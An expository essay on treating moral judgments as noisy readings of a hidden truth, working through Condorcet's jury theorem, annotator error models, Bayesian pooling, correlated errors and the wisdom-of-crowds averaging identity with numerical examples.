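# Estimating moral truth from fallible human judges: jury theorems, annotator models and the wisdom of crowds

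## What does it mean to treat moral judgments as noisy readings of a hidden truth?

Some statistical methods treat people's judgments as fallible measurements. A thermometer that is often a degree or two out still carries information about the temperature, and many such thermometers together usually carry more. Similarly, a statistician can suppose that a question has a right answer, that people report it with some error, and that the answer can be inferred from enough reports. Epidemiologists apply this idea to doctors' diagnoses, and some political theorists use it to defend majority rule. Applying it to right and wrong raises further problems, because nobody can look up the right answer afterwards, and it is unclear how much one must already believe about morality to use the method.

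Suppose five people work down a list of acts and mark each one "wrong" or "not wrong".

| Act | Jane | Eric | Amir | Rosa | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat | wrong | not wrong | not wrong | wrong | not wrong |
| Lying to spare a friend's feelings | not wrong | not wrong | wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Keeping extra change a cashier hands over by mistake | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong |
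| Reading a teenage child's diary | wrong | not wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong |

The judges disagree on every row of the table, and nobody has an answer key. The methods all assume that each row has a hidden answer, which statisticians call latent because no one observes it, and that each judge (here a person, but possibly a group or a machine) errs at some rate. The verdicts are the only data, and the methods use them to infer the answers and often the error rates as well. In its general set-up, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* uses s for the right answer, v₁ to vₙ for the votes of n judges, and F for the rule that turns the votes into one group answer. Judge i is right when vᵢ = s, and the group is right when F(v₁, …, vₙ) = s.

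Treating the five people's judgments as readings of one hidden truth requires that they answer the same question. If Jane imagines a parent who fears for the child's life, and Eric imagines one who is merely curious, their verdicts on the diary are readings of two different things. The hidden answer also usually has both an empirical and a moral part. Whether eating meat is wrong depends partly on empirical facts, such as what animals can feel, and partly on what those facts imply morally, so a judge can be wrong about either.

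The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, treated judgments as fallible readings of a hidden truth in his 1785 *Essai* on the probability of majority decisions, and he had moral questions in mind. In the preface, translated by Barnett in *The French Connection*, he credits his mentor Turgot with the belief that truths of "the moral and political sciences" can be as certain as those of physics. Condorcet held that one choice is objectively best and that voters sometimes misperceive it, so a voting rule should pick the alternative most likely to be best, as *Condorcet's theory of voting* (1990) explains. His famous theorem about majorities comes from the simplest case, in which voters have equal insight, do not influence one another and vote in good faith. A later part of the *Essai* relaxes those assumptions. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, studied estimates instead of votes. The median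 of 787 guesses at the dressed weight of an ox at a show in Plymouth was 1,207 pounds, against a true weight of 1,198. Galton could check the guesses because the ox was weighed. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used patient records to show how to estimate each observer's error rates even when the patient's "true" response is not available. Moral judgment is closer to their problem than to Galton's, because there is no independent measurement to check it against.

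### Reliability, consistency and independence

A judge's *reliability*, which writers on jury theorems call competence, is the probability that the judge gives the right answer. It is always specific to a judge and a class of questions. Rosa might be right on nine in ten questions about promises and half of all questions about animals, and a single figure for her would average the two. A random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so a judge is *better than chance* when reliability exceeds 1/2. With four possible answers, each equally likely to be guessed, the chance level is 1/4.

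*Consistency* is how often a judge gives the same verdict when asked the same question again. It is easy to measure because it needs no answer key, but people easily mistake it for reliability. If Tom marks the same acts "not wrong" every month for a year, he is perfectly consistent, but he could be mistaken about every one of them.

Suppose Jane and Eric each have a reliability of 0.8, whichever answer is right. Their verdicts are *conditionally independent* if, given the right answer, knowing Jane's verdict doesn't help predict Eric's. In that case, the probability that both are right is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the probability that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the probability that they disagree is the remaining 0.32.

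Even if Jane's and Eric's verdicts are conditionally independent, they are still related. If half the acts on a long list are wrong, Eric answers "wrong" half the time overall, but 68% of the time on the acts that Jane has called wrong (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). They tend to agree because they are both tracking the same answer, and conditional independence excludes any other reason for them to agree. This condition is demanding, and keeping the two apart while they vote is not enough to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists common causes that link the votes of people who never influence each other, such as shared evidence, a shared language or set of concepts, and even the heat of the room. If Jane and Eric grew up with the same sermons, an error in the sermons can turn up in both their verdicts.

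### From verdicts back to answers

Bayes' rule is the standard way to make the backward step. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Jane calls an act wrong with probability 0.8 if it is wrong and 0.2 if it isn't. Her verdict of "wrong" then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and someone who began at even odds should move to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. When judges are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so a second verdict of "wrong" from Eric, who is as reliable as Jane, brings the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If Eric had answered "not wrong", his ratio of 1/4 would have cancelled hers and returned the odds to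 even. A judge with a reliability of exactly 1/2 has a ratio of 1, so their verdict doesn't change the odds.

If Jane's and Eric's errors have a common source, multiplying the two ratios overstates the evidence. In each row below, both judges still have a reliability of 0.8 and the starting odds are even.

| How their errors relate | Both right | Both mistaken | Split | Odds that the act is wrong, after two verdicts of "wrong" |
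|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent | 64% | 4% | 32% | 16 to 1 (94%) |
| Partly from a common cause | 70% | 10% | 20% | 7 to 1 (88%) |
| Eric copies Jane | 80% | 20% | 0% | 4 to 1 (80%) |

The judges agree most often in the last row, and there their agreement is worth least. Eric's vote adds nothing to Jane's.

A judge may also err more in one direction than the other. A stern judge might condemn 90% of the acts that are wrong but also 40% of those that aren't. A verdict of "wrong" from this judge has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. A verdict of "not wrong" has a ratio of 0.1/0.6 = 1/6, which is much stronger evidence because it favors "not wrong" by 6 to 1. A single reliability figure doesn't show this difference, so many models give each judge a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the judge returns each possible verdict for each true answer.

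In the row about the cashier's change, four judges answered "wrong" and one "not wrong". If the starting odds are even, the verdicts are conditionally independent and every judge has a reliability of 0.8, the "not wrong" verdict cancels one "wrong" verdict, and the remaining three give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 in favour of "wrong". With a reliability of 0.55, the same five verdicts give odds of less than 2 to 1. With a reliability of 0.2, they give 64 to 1 in favour of "not wrong", because a verdict from someone who is usually mistaken is evidence for the opposite answer. We can't determine the judges' reliability from this row alone.

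The starting odds also need a source, and they are themselves an opinion about morality. Someone who thinks beforehand that only one act in ten on such a list is wrong starts at odds of 1 to 9. Two independent verdicts of "wrong" from judges like Jane and Eric raise those odds to only 16 to 9, or about 64%.

In practice, analysts make an assumption about how accurate the raters are. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes software for fitting the Dawid and Skene model and several extensions of it. By default, the software starts from a loosely held expectation that raters are right about 60% of the time. The paper's examples are anaesthetists rating patients and dentists examining teeth. It is reasonable to expect trained dentists to detect decay better than chance, partly because their judgments can be checked against other evidence,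 such as what they find when they drill. We have no comparable independent check on moral judges.

### What the hidden truth has to be

These calculations assume that there is something for a judge to be right about. This assumption is weaker than critics often suppose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, jury theorems need only a fact about which answer is correct, and that fact must not depend on who is in the group, how they deliberate or how their votes are combined.

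They need that much because otherwise there would be nothing to estimate. If "wrong" simply meant "called wrong by most of these five people", the majority would be right about the diary by definition, and its error rate would be zero. The same would be true of any other five people used to define the word, however careless they were.

*Moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, supplies such a fact directly. *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* (Schamberger, 2021) gives the standard illustration. If gender discrimination is wrong, a realist holds that it is wrong even in a society where everyone approves of it. A unanimous panel from that society would then be mistaken. The model allows for this because it treats the truth and the verdicts as separate variables.

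Some constructivist views also fit the model. On these views people make moral facts, for example through the norms a community comes to accept, and it matters for the model that they do so before the judges give their verdicts. In a village with a long-settled custom of returning extra change, five residents asked about the custom can misremember it or mistake their own habits for it. Their verdicts can therefore be more or less accurate readings of a norm they did not create by voting. The hidden answer is then an answer for that community. Realists will say that this changes the subject, and it does change what we learn from the result. The distinction between reading a norm and making it also weakens as the panel includes more of the people whose attitudes constitute the norm.

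People disagree about how independent the standard for moral judgments must be. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, quotes the political philosopher Joshua Cohen, who wanted a standard "independent of current consensus and the outcomes of votes". The village custom is independent of the outcomes of votes, but not of current consensus if it consists in what the villagers now accept. Independence from votes is enough for the statistics, but someone who hopes to learn whether the consensus itself is mistaken also needs a standard independent of that consensus.

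Other metaethical views leave the model with nothing to estimate. The non-cognitivists described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) deny that moral convictions are beliefs. For them, judging that meat-eating is wrong is something like disliking it or wanting it to stop. When Jane condemns it and Eric doesn't, their attitudes conflict, but neither attitude is true or false, so "the probability that Jane is right" has no meaning and her reliability is undefined.

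Crude subjectivism fails for a different reason. If Jane's verdict means only that she disapproves, and Eric's only that he does not, both can be true. Each verdict then concerns a separate fact, so pooling them would be like averaging two people's body temperatures to find out who has a fever. Nihilists, who hold that there are no moral facts, would say that every verdict of "wrong" in the table is mistaken, a conclusion that does not depend on statistics.

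Whichever of these views is correct, a program that fits a hidden-answer model to enough verdicts will output a most probable answer for each act and an error rate for each judge. It would do so even if the judges were only voicing attitudes. Even in medicine, Pullin and his co-authors describe the aim cautiously, as estimating the true class of each item "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". So a model's good fit to the data is not by itself evidence that moral truths exist.

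The existence of a correct answer also doesn't imply that anyone is good at finding it. Schamberger argues that epistemic democrats, who defend democracy by its chance of reaching correct decisions, face a problem whichever account of correctness they choose. Under realism, he doubts that voters are on average better than chance. If correctness depends on convention or majority opinion, he doubts that they will be both competent and sincere. He is writing about legislatures, and panelists filling in a questionnaire have fewer motives to vote against their beliefs, so his worry about sincerity probably applies less to them than his worry about competence.

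### Truth, compromise and opinion

A count of moral judgments can serve several purposes besides finding the truth. A pollster who reports that three of the five judges condemn reading the diary is describing opinion, and the report is accurate if the pollster counted correctly, whether or not reading the diary is wrong.

A family that must agree on a rule about diaries may adopt the majority view because that treats everyone equally. Condorcet wrote in his preface that societies first adopted majority rule to keep the peace, not to avoid error, but he also wanted decisions to conform to the truth. Galton's median can be read as the result of a vote or as an estimate of the truth. He first justified it as the one estimate that a majority would not reject as too high or too low, and only then compared it with the weight of the ox.

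When judges differ in reliability, the verdict most likely to be true can differ from the majority opinion and from a fair compromise. Suppose one judge with a reliability of 0.95 calls an act wrong and two judges, each with a reliability of 0.8, call it not wrong, all three conditionally independent. The first verdict has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of "wrong", and the other two have a combined ratio of 16 against, so from even prior odds the act is slightly more likely to be wrong than not. Someone who wants the truth therefore has reason to side with the one judge, although a fair compromise might well follow the other two. Jury theorems and annotator models are attempts to find the truth, so the objection that they give people unequal weight does not count against their accuracy, though it may be a good reason for not letting them settle what the family does.

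## When is a majority more likely to be right than its members?

If judges are equally reliable, err independently and face a yes-or-no question on which neither answer starts out more likely, simple majority voting makes the best use of their verdicts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Condorcet's jury theorem is about how good that best use is. Suppose every judge has the same reliability *p*, *p* is above 1/2, and one judge's being right has no bearing on whether any other judge is right. Then the majority verdict of a larger group is more likely to be right than that of a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows without limit. (Group sizes are odd throughout, to avoid ties.)

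If three independent judges each have a reliability of 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. The same kind of calculation gives the other figures below.

| Number of judges | Each judge 0.4 | Each judge 0.51 | Each judge 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
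| 3 | 0.352 | 0.515 | 0.648 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

The limit follows from the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent draws is likely to be close to its expected value. If each judge scores 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score is *p*, so the share of right verdicts in a large group is very likely to be close to *p*. Since *p* is above 1/2, that share is very likely to be a majority. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely an average is to stray far from its expected value, the majority fails with probability at most *p*(1 − *p*)/[*n*(*p* − 1/2)²]. At *p* = 0.6 this is 24/*n*, so 2,400 judges bring the risk to 1% or less. The bound is loose, since 101 judges already fail only about 2% of the time.

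It takes a different argument to show that the probability rises at every step. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, give one in an appendix. Add two judges to a group of *n*. They can overturn the majority only if it rests on a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. Sometimes this corrects a mistake and sometimes it creates one, and the corrections outnumber the new mistakes in the ratio *p* to 1 − *p*. If M(*n*) is the probability that a majority of *n* judges is right, and C is the number of ways to choose (*n* + 1)/2 judges from *n*, then

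M(*n* + 2) = M(*n*) + (2*p* − 1) × C × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^((*n*+1)/2)

When *p* is 0.6, the formula gives a majority of three judges an accuracy of 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.648, as before. The second term has the same sign as 2*p* − 1, so each new pair of judges makes the majority more accurate if *p* is above 1/2 and less accurate if *p* is below it.

That last clause is the reverse theorem. Judges with a reliability of 0.4 are mistaken 60% of the time, so the theorem applies to their mistakes, and a majority of 101 of them is right only 2% of the time. Under the heading "The sting in Condorcet's tail", the political theorist Robert Goodin points out that if a large electorate splits 60–40, the average voter's reliability must be either 0.60 or 0.40, and the count alone doesn't show which.

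Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that being worse than chance across the board is unstable, because a person who notices it can start giving the opposite verdict. Weather forecasters can make this correction because they learn the next day whether they were right. Moral judges rarely get such feedback, so whether they beat chance is a separate question.

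### Which facts to hold fixed

Condorcet's own version of the jury theorem requires the judges' chances of being right to be unconditionally independent. Even judges who never meet can violate this condition. Suppose two stern judges each judge 90% of wrong acts correctly and 60% of other acts correctly, and half the acts are wrong. Each has an overall reliability of 0.75. If their verdicts are conditionally independent given the right answer, both are right with probability (0.81 + 0.36)/2 = 0.585, whereas unconditional independence would make it 0.75² = 0.5625. The probability is higher because when one judge is right, the act is more likely to be wrong, and the other judge is more likely to be right about wrong acts.

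The *conditional jury theorem* deals with this by holding fixed a set of facts, such as what the right answer is. For each way those facts could turn out, the judges must be right independently of one another and share a reliability above 1/2. Condorcet's conclusions then hold in each case, and so they hold overall.

If we condition on the right answer, judges must beat chance both on acts that are wrong and on acts that aren't, which is stricter than beating chance overall. On a list where four acts in five are wrong, someone who condemns everything is right 80% of the time but is never right about the acts that aren't wrong.

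Even when we hold the right answer fixed, votes can have other causes in common. Dietrich gives an extreme example. Suppose we learn the right answer, and also that 99 of the first 100 voters missed it. We would expect the next voter to miss it too, because something has probably misled them all. But if votes were independent given the right answer, the earlier errors would not make the next voter more likely to be wrong.

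The remedy is to hold more facts fixed. Suppose everyone on a panel has read the same newspaper story about a mother who saved her son's life by reading his diary. The story may sway all of them, so we hold it fixed, along with any discussion they had and every other common cause. Only private factors can then vary, such as who slept badly or who only skimmed the story. According to a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, events that do not influence one another are independent once their common causes are fixed. It is then reasonable to assume that the panellists' judgments are independent, as long as they don't copy each other.

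But reliability is now much harder to achieve, because the panellists must be more likely right than mistaken *given that story*. If reading a child's diary is usually wrong and the story makes it look admirable, they probably aren't. Dietrich concludes that independence is plausible only if we hold many facts fixed, while better-than-chance reliability is plausible only if we hold few fixed. People may well be right about most of the questions they meet, but hardly anyone is more likely right than mistaken on every misleading one.

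The two assumptions are compatible, and both might hold in some situations. The encyclopedia's example is a group of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient, so every extra doctor adds new evidence. Even then, something about the patient's body could spoil all the tests at once. Moral panels are usually further from meeting both assumptions, because an extra panellist mostly adds another interpretation of considerations the others already have.

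Dietrich adds that an observer usually can't tell whether a given case is misleading. The observer may see that the newspaper story pushes nearly everyone towards "not wrong". The panellists' reliability in this case is then close to 1 if reading the diary is not wrong, and close to 0 if it is. The observer can't tell which without already knowing whether reading the diary is wrong, which is the question the panel was asked.

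### The ceiling on large groups

Even if voters beat chance on average, a majority can be less reliable than a single voter when some problems mislead them. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine voters who face easy and difficult problems equally often, and who are right with probability 0.99 on the easy ones and 0.49 on the difficult ones. A single voter is right 74% of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right about 71% of the time, and one among 10,001 only about 51%, because a crowd that large is almost always wrong on the difficult problems.

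Their own theorem, the *competence-sensitive jury theorem*, keeps the long list of fixed facts but makes a weaker assumption about the judges. For any margin ε, favourable circumstances that give the judges a reliability of 1/2 + ε must be at least as probable as misleading ones that give them a reliability of 1/2 − ε. So a reliability of 0.7 must be at least as probable as one of 0.3, and 0.51 at least as probable as 0.49. The voters in the example fail this condition because their reliability is 0.49 half the time and never 0.51. Where the condition holds, larger groups are still more likely to be right, but their probability of being right generally levels off below 1.

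The ceiling comes from averaging over the circumstances:

P(majority right) = sum over all circumstances of P(circumstances) × P(majority right in those circumstances)

As the group grows, the last factor tends to 1 in favourable circumstances, by Condorcet's theorem, and to 0 in misleading ones, by the reverse theorem. In neutral circumstances it stays at 1/2, whatever the size of the group. The limit is therefore

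P(favourable) + ½ × P(neutral)

The condition about margins doesn't affect the limit, but it guarantees that the majority's probability of being right rises as the group grows. A majority of judges at 0.3 is right exactly as often as a majority of judges at 0.7 is wrong. Enlarging the group therefore raises the majority's accuracy in a 0.7 case by as much as it lowers it in a 0.3 case, so there is no net loss if 0.7 cases are at least as common.

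Suppose a panel judges many moral questions about family life. On 70% of them the shared circumstances are favourable, and each panellist is right with probability 0.7. On 25% the circumstances are misleading, and the probability is 0.3. On the remaining 5% they are neutral, and the probability is 0.5. As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy approaches a ceiling of 0.70 + 0.025 = 0.725. The last column below shows the accuracy someone would predict by applying Condorcet's original theorem if they knew only that a single panellist is right 59% of the time.

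| Panel size | Probability that the majority is right | Prediction from Condorcet's original theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 101 | 0.725 | 0.97 |

The two columns hardly differ for a small panel. At 101 members, the panel's accuracy has reached its ceiling, and the original theorem gives a 3% risk of error, but the real risk is more than 27%. That ceiling doesn't depend on how badly the circumstances mislead the panellists. Even if they were right 49% of the time in the misleading cases, a big enough panel would still get nearly all of those cases wrong.

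An opinion leader can create the same kind of ceiling. In a classical model described in the encyclopedia entry, each judge copies the leader with probability *f* and otherwise thinks alone. Suppose everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time when thinking alone. When the leader is wrong, each other judge is right with probability (1 − *f*) × 0.6, which is below 1/2 if *f* exceeds 1/6. With *f* above 1/6, a huge majority is right almost exactly when the leader is, 60% of the time, even if the judges usually think for themselves.

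Raising the ceiling requires changing the circumstances. Dietrich and Spiekermann apply this to deliberation, which people often say destroys independence. Their theorem treats a discussion as one more common cause to hold fixed, so its effect depends on whether it makes hard cases easier. If discussion turned 10 of the 25 percentage points of misleading cases into favourable ones, the panel's ceiling would rise to 0.825. Discussion can also make cases harder, when people share misleading evidence or follow a bad leader, and the theorem doesn't predict which effect it will have in a particular group.

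### Unequal judges

All three theorems assume that the judges are equally reliable. When their reliability differs, adding judges can make the majority verdict worse. Suppose Rosa is right about promises 90% of the time, and two people who are each right 60% of the time join her. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so it would be better to ask Rosa alone. The newcomers change the verdict only when both disagree with her. If they are equally reliable, they are more likely to be right than she is in those cases only if each is right more than 75% of the time.

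If each new judge is less reliable than the last, and reliability falls towards 1/2 quickly enough, the majority's probability of being right can also fall towards 1/2 as the group grows. In Dietrich's version of Condorcet's theorem, it is enough for the judges' average reliability to settle above 1/2 for the majority's probability of being right to approach 1. A population in which 60% have a reliability of 0.8 and 40% have a reliability of 0.3 meets this condition, because its average is 0.6. Even then, adding judges may sometimes make the majority less likely to be right.

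The encyclopedia entry gives two main defences of larger groups. The first is to choose members at random, so that a larger group is a new, larger sample rather than the best judges plus some worse ones. The second is that we often don't know who the better judges are, and anything we use to identify them, such as a university degree, may mislead us. The political philosopher David Estlund holds that people excluded on such uncertain grounds could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. The second defence is strongest for moral questions, where we have no record of who has been right.

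### More than two answers

Moral questions often have more than two possible answers. An act might be required, permitted, permitted but unkind, or forbidden. *Epistemic democracy* (List, 2001) extends Condorcet's theorem to such questions under plurality voting, where the answer with the most votes wins even without a majority. Judges must still vote independently given the right answer, and each must be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, but their chance of being right can be well below 1/2. For example, if each judge has a 30% chance of choosing the right answer and 25%, 25% and 20% chances of choosing the three wrong ones, the vote shares in a large enough group will be close to those percentages, and the right answer will almost certainly win.

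With more than two possible answers, beating a random guess is not enough to make a large group reliable. If judges choose the right one of four answers 30% of the time and one tempting wrong answer 40% of the time, they beat the chance level of 25%, but the most common answer in a large group will almost certainly be the wrong one.

The wording of the options also affects whether a majority is reliable. Suppose judges must choose between one very specific rule, "lying is wrong except to prevent serious physical harm", and "some other rule is correct". Suppose also that the specific rule is correct one time in ten, and that each judge accepts it 30% of the time when it is correct and rejects it 95% of the time when it isn't. Each judge is then right 88.5% of the time overall, but the majority of a large group would reject the specific rule nearly every time it was correct. Estlund raised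 a version of this problem against jury theorems, and it is most serious where one option is much more specific than the other.

For rankings, Peyton Young's reading of Condorcet in *Condorcet's theory of voting* treats each comparison between two options as a separate fallible reading. Imagine nine judges who rank three acts from worst to least bad:

- four judges: reading the diary, keeping the change, telling the white lie
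- three judges: keeping the change, telling the white lie, reading the diary
- two judges: telling the white lie, reading the diary, keeping the change

Majorities hold that the diary is worse than the change (6–3), that the change is worse than the lie (7–2), and that the lie is worse than the diary (5–4). These verdicts form a cycle, so at least one must be mistaken. On Young's reading, the ranking most likely to be correct is the one that agrees with the most individual comparisons. Here that is diary, change, lie, from worst to least bad, which agrees with 17 of the 27 comparisons and overrules only the 5–4 majority. The next best ranking, change, lie, diary, agrees with 15. If each comparison is right with probability 0.6 and all rankings start out equally likely, the first ranking is 1.5² = 2.25 times as probable as the second.

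### Majorities on linked claims

Majorities can also contradict themselves on yes-or-no questions when the questions are logically connected. Suppose Jane thinks eating meat is wrong, and Eric and Amir don't. All three agree that it is wrong only if both of these claims are true: (A) it causes animals serious suffering, and (B) causing such suffering for a meal is wrong.

| Judge | A | B | A and B |
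|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Eric | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Amir | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts A, accepts B and rejects "A and B". Someone who wants a verdict on meat could take the majority's answer to the final question or infer the verdict from its answers on A and B. The two procedures give opposite verdicts here, and which is more reliable depends on what the judges are good at.

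Suppose each judge is right about A and about B with probability 0.6, with independent errors, and both claims are true. A judge accepts both with probability 0.36. Because this is below one half, the reverse theorem implies that a majority of 101 judges will almost never accept "A and B" in a direct vote. If the same judges voted on A and B separately, both claims would win majorities with probability 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96. If one or both claims were false, a direct vote on the conclusion would do well, because a judge who rejects either claim rejects the conclusion. Judges who beat chance on each part of a moral argument may therefore do worse than chance on its conclusion, but only when the conclusion is true.

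In *When to Defer to Majority Testimony*, Pettit (2006) uses this kind of inconsistency to ask when a person should give way to a majority. He supposes that the others are as intelligent, informed and impartial as you are and reached their views without deferring to anyone. If most of them saw a car pass a green light and you remember it as red, you should give way, and he accepts Condorcet's theorem as a reason to do so. If most of them think that abortion is not a grave wrong and you think it is, he holds that you shouldn't change your mind on that ground alone, because a belief about abortion is tied to many others, while the belief about the light is tied to very few.

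Pettit considers three ways of deferring to a majority on a belief that is tied to your other beliefs. You could change only that belief, but it would then clash with the others. You could adopt the majority's view wherever it differs from yours, which could leave you believing A, B and "not both". Or you could change one belief and adjust the rest to fit, but the result depends on where you begin. If you reject both A and B, you end up accepting only the one you start with.

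A stricter threshold avoids some of this trouble. If 70% accept A and 70% accept B, at least 40% accept both, so at most 60% can deny "A and B". Anyone who defers only to majorities of 70% or more therefore avoids this contradiction. With a 60% threshold it is possible, because as few as 20% might accept both claims and the other 80% would deny the conjunction. Any threshold above two-thirds rules out the contradiction for two claims and their conjunction. For *k* claims and their conjunction, the threshold must exceed *k*/(*k* + 1), which is about 91% for ten claims.

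Pettit concludes that for beliefs with many ties to other beliefs, "whether you like it or not, you are on your own". His argument is a good one against adopting the majority's verdicts one by one. It is a weaker reason to ignore them, because he sets aside the option of becoming more or less confident without switching sides. If Jane, Eric and Amir each have a reliability of 0.6 and we start from even odds, a claim that two of them accept and one rejects is 60% likely to be true. If A and B each get that split and are otherwise unrelated, "A and B" is 36% likely. We can consistently think that A is probably true, that B is probably true and that they are probably not both true. The contradiction appears only when we round each probability to a plain yes or no.

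## Does averaging people's moral ratings cancel their errors?

Many moral judgments come in degrees, and reducing them to yes or no loses information. Jane and Eric may both think it wrong to read a child's diary, but she rates it 60 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 100 (monstrous) and he rates it 30. People also compare harms, for example by saying how many broken arms would be as bad as one death. The obvious way to combine such numbers is to average them, in the hope that overestimates and underestimates will cancel.

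Averaging ratings to cancel errors assumes more than a jury theorem does. There must be a true degree of badness, and the judges must use the scale in the same way. If Eric never rates any act above 50, he may mean by 30 what Jane means by 60.

The hope that averaging cancels errors goes back to Francis Galton's study of a competition to guess an ox's weight, in which the median guess was off by less than 1%. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found small copying errors in the published figures. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, the same as the mean of the 787 guesses, and the median was 1,208. Individual guesses were much less accurate, with a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, and only one competitor guessed the exact weight. Galton supposed that the average competitor was about as fit to judge the ox as the average voter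 is to judge most political issues. He gave no evidence for this, and he remarked that the guesses were "unbiassed by passion", which moral ratings often aren't.

### Error and diversity

An exact identity connects the error of an average to the errors of the people in it. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, call it the diversity prediction theorem:

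error of the average = average individual error − diversity

All three quantities are squared distances. Diversity is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. Suppose the true value of an act is 50, and three judges rate it 40, 60 and 80, so that their mean is 60.

| Rating | Squared distance from the truth (50) | Squared distance from the mean (60) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 400 |
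| 60 | 100 | 0 |
| 80 | 900 | 400 |
| Average | 366.7 | 266.7 |

The difference is 366.7 − 266.7 = 100, which is the squared distance between 60 and 50.

This always works because each judge's error is the sum of two parts, the judge's difference from the mean and the mean's difference from the truth. When we square the sum and average over the judges, the cross term disappears, because differences from a mean add up to zero. The identity holds for any number in place of the true value of 50, even one unrelated to what the judges rated. If the truth were 90, for example, the average individual squared error would be 1,166.7 and the squared error of the mean would be 900, so the difference would again be 266.7.

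So the squared error of the mean rating is lower than the judges' average squared error by the same amount wherever the moral truth lies, and we can calculate that amount without knowing the truth. But the mean can still be far from the truth, and more diversity doesn't guarantee a better mean. If the third judge answers 100 instead of 80, diversity rises from 266.7 to 622.2, and the squared error of the mean rises too, from 100 to 277.8.

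The result also depends on using squared error, as a commenter on *The error of crowds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. Suppose half of a panel rates eating meat 0, the other half rates it 100, and one half is right. The mean of 50 has a squared error of 2,500, against an average of 5,000 for the individual judges. But a judge picked at random is exactly right half the time, so the mean is an improvement only if a certain error of 50 is better than an even chance of an error of 100.

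### The errors that averaging leaves

To learn how close the mean is likely to be, we need assumptions about where the errors come from. Suppose *n* judges rate acts of some kind, and they are alike in the following respects:

- *b* is their *bias*, the amount by which their ratings are too high or too low on average.
- σ² is the variance of one judge's error around that bias, so σ is roughly the size of a typical deviation.
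- ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

Then

expected squared error of the mean = *b*² + (σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The second term is the variance of an average, which is the sum of *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by *n*². If ρ is 0, this term equals σ²/*n* and approaches 0 as the group grows. If ρ is positive and doesn't change with group size, the term shrinks only as far as ρσ². The term *b*² doesn't contain *n*, so adding more people doesn't reduce a shared bias.

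The table takes σ to be 20 points on the 100-point scale and gives the square root of the expected squared error.

| Judges | Independent, no bias | Correlation 0.1, no bias | Correlation 0.1, bias of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 11.8 |

We can also express the effect of correlation as an equivalent number of independent judges. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports Clemen and Winkler's 1985 formula, in which *n* experts with equal pairwise correlation ρ are equivalent to *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand judges are equivalent to 1,000/100.9, or about ten. Going from a thousand judges to a million adds less than a tenth of a judge, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, the limit is a little over three.

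The average correlation between people's errors can change as a group grows. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a suitable voting rule still converges on the correct answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small in large populations. That could happen if people's errors were correlated only within households, since nearly all pairs of people in a city live apart, but not if everyone had read the same newspaper story about the mother and the diary.

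Both problems are hard to detect from the ratings. Under these assumptions, the expected variance among the judges is (1 − ρ)σ², because an error they all share shifts every rating by the same amount. In the last row of the table, an analyst would see a standard deviation of about 19 points, divide it by the square root of 1,000, and report a margin of 0.6 points, when the real figure is nearly 12.

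Asking the same people again doesn't remove the bias either. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* fits the same kind of curve to averages over different people and to averages of one person's repeated estimates. In both cases, error falls towards a floor as more estimates are averaged.

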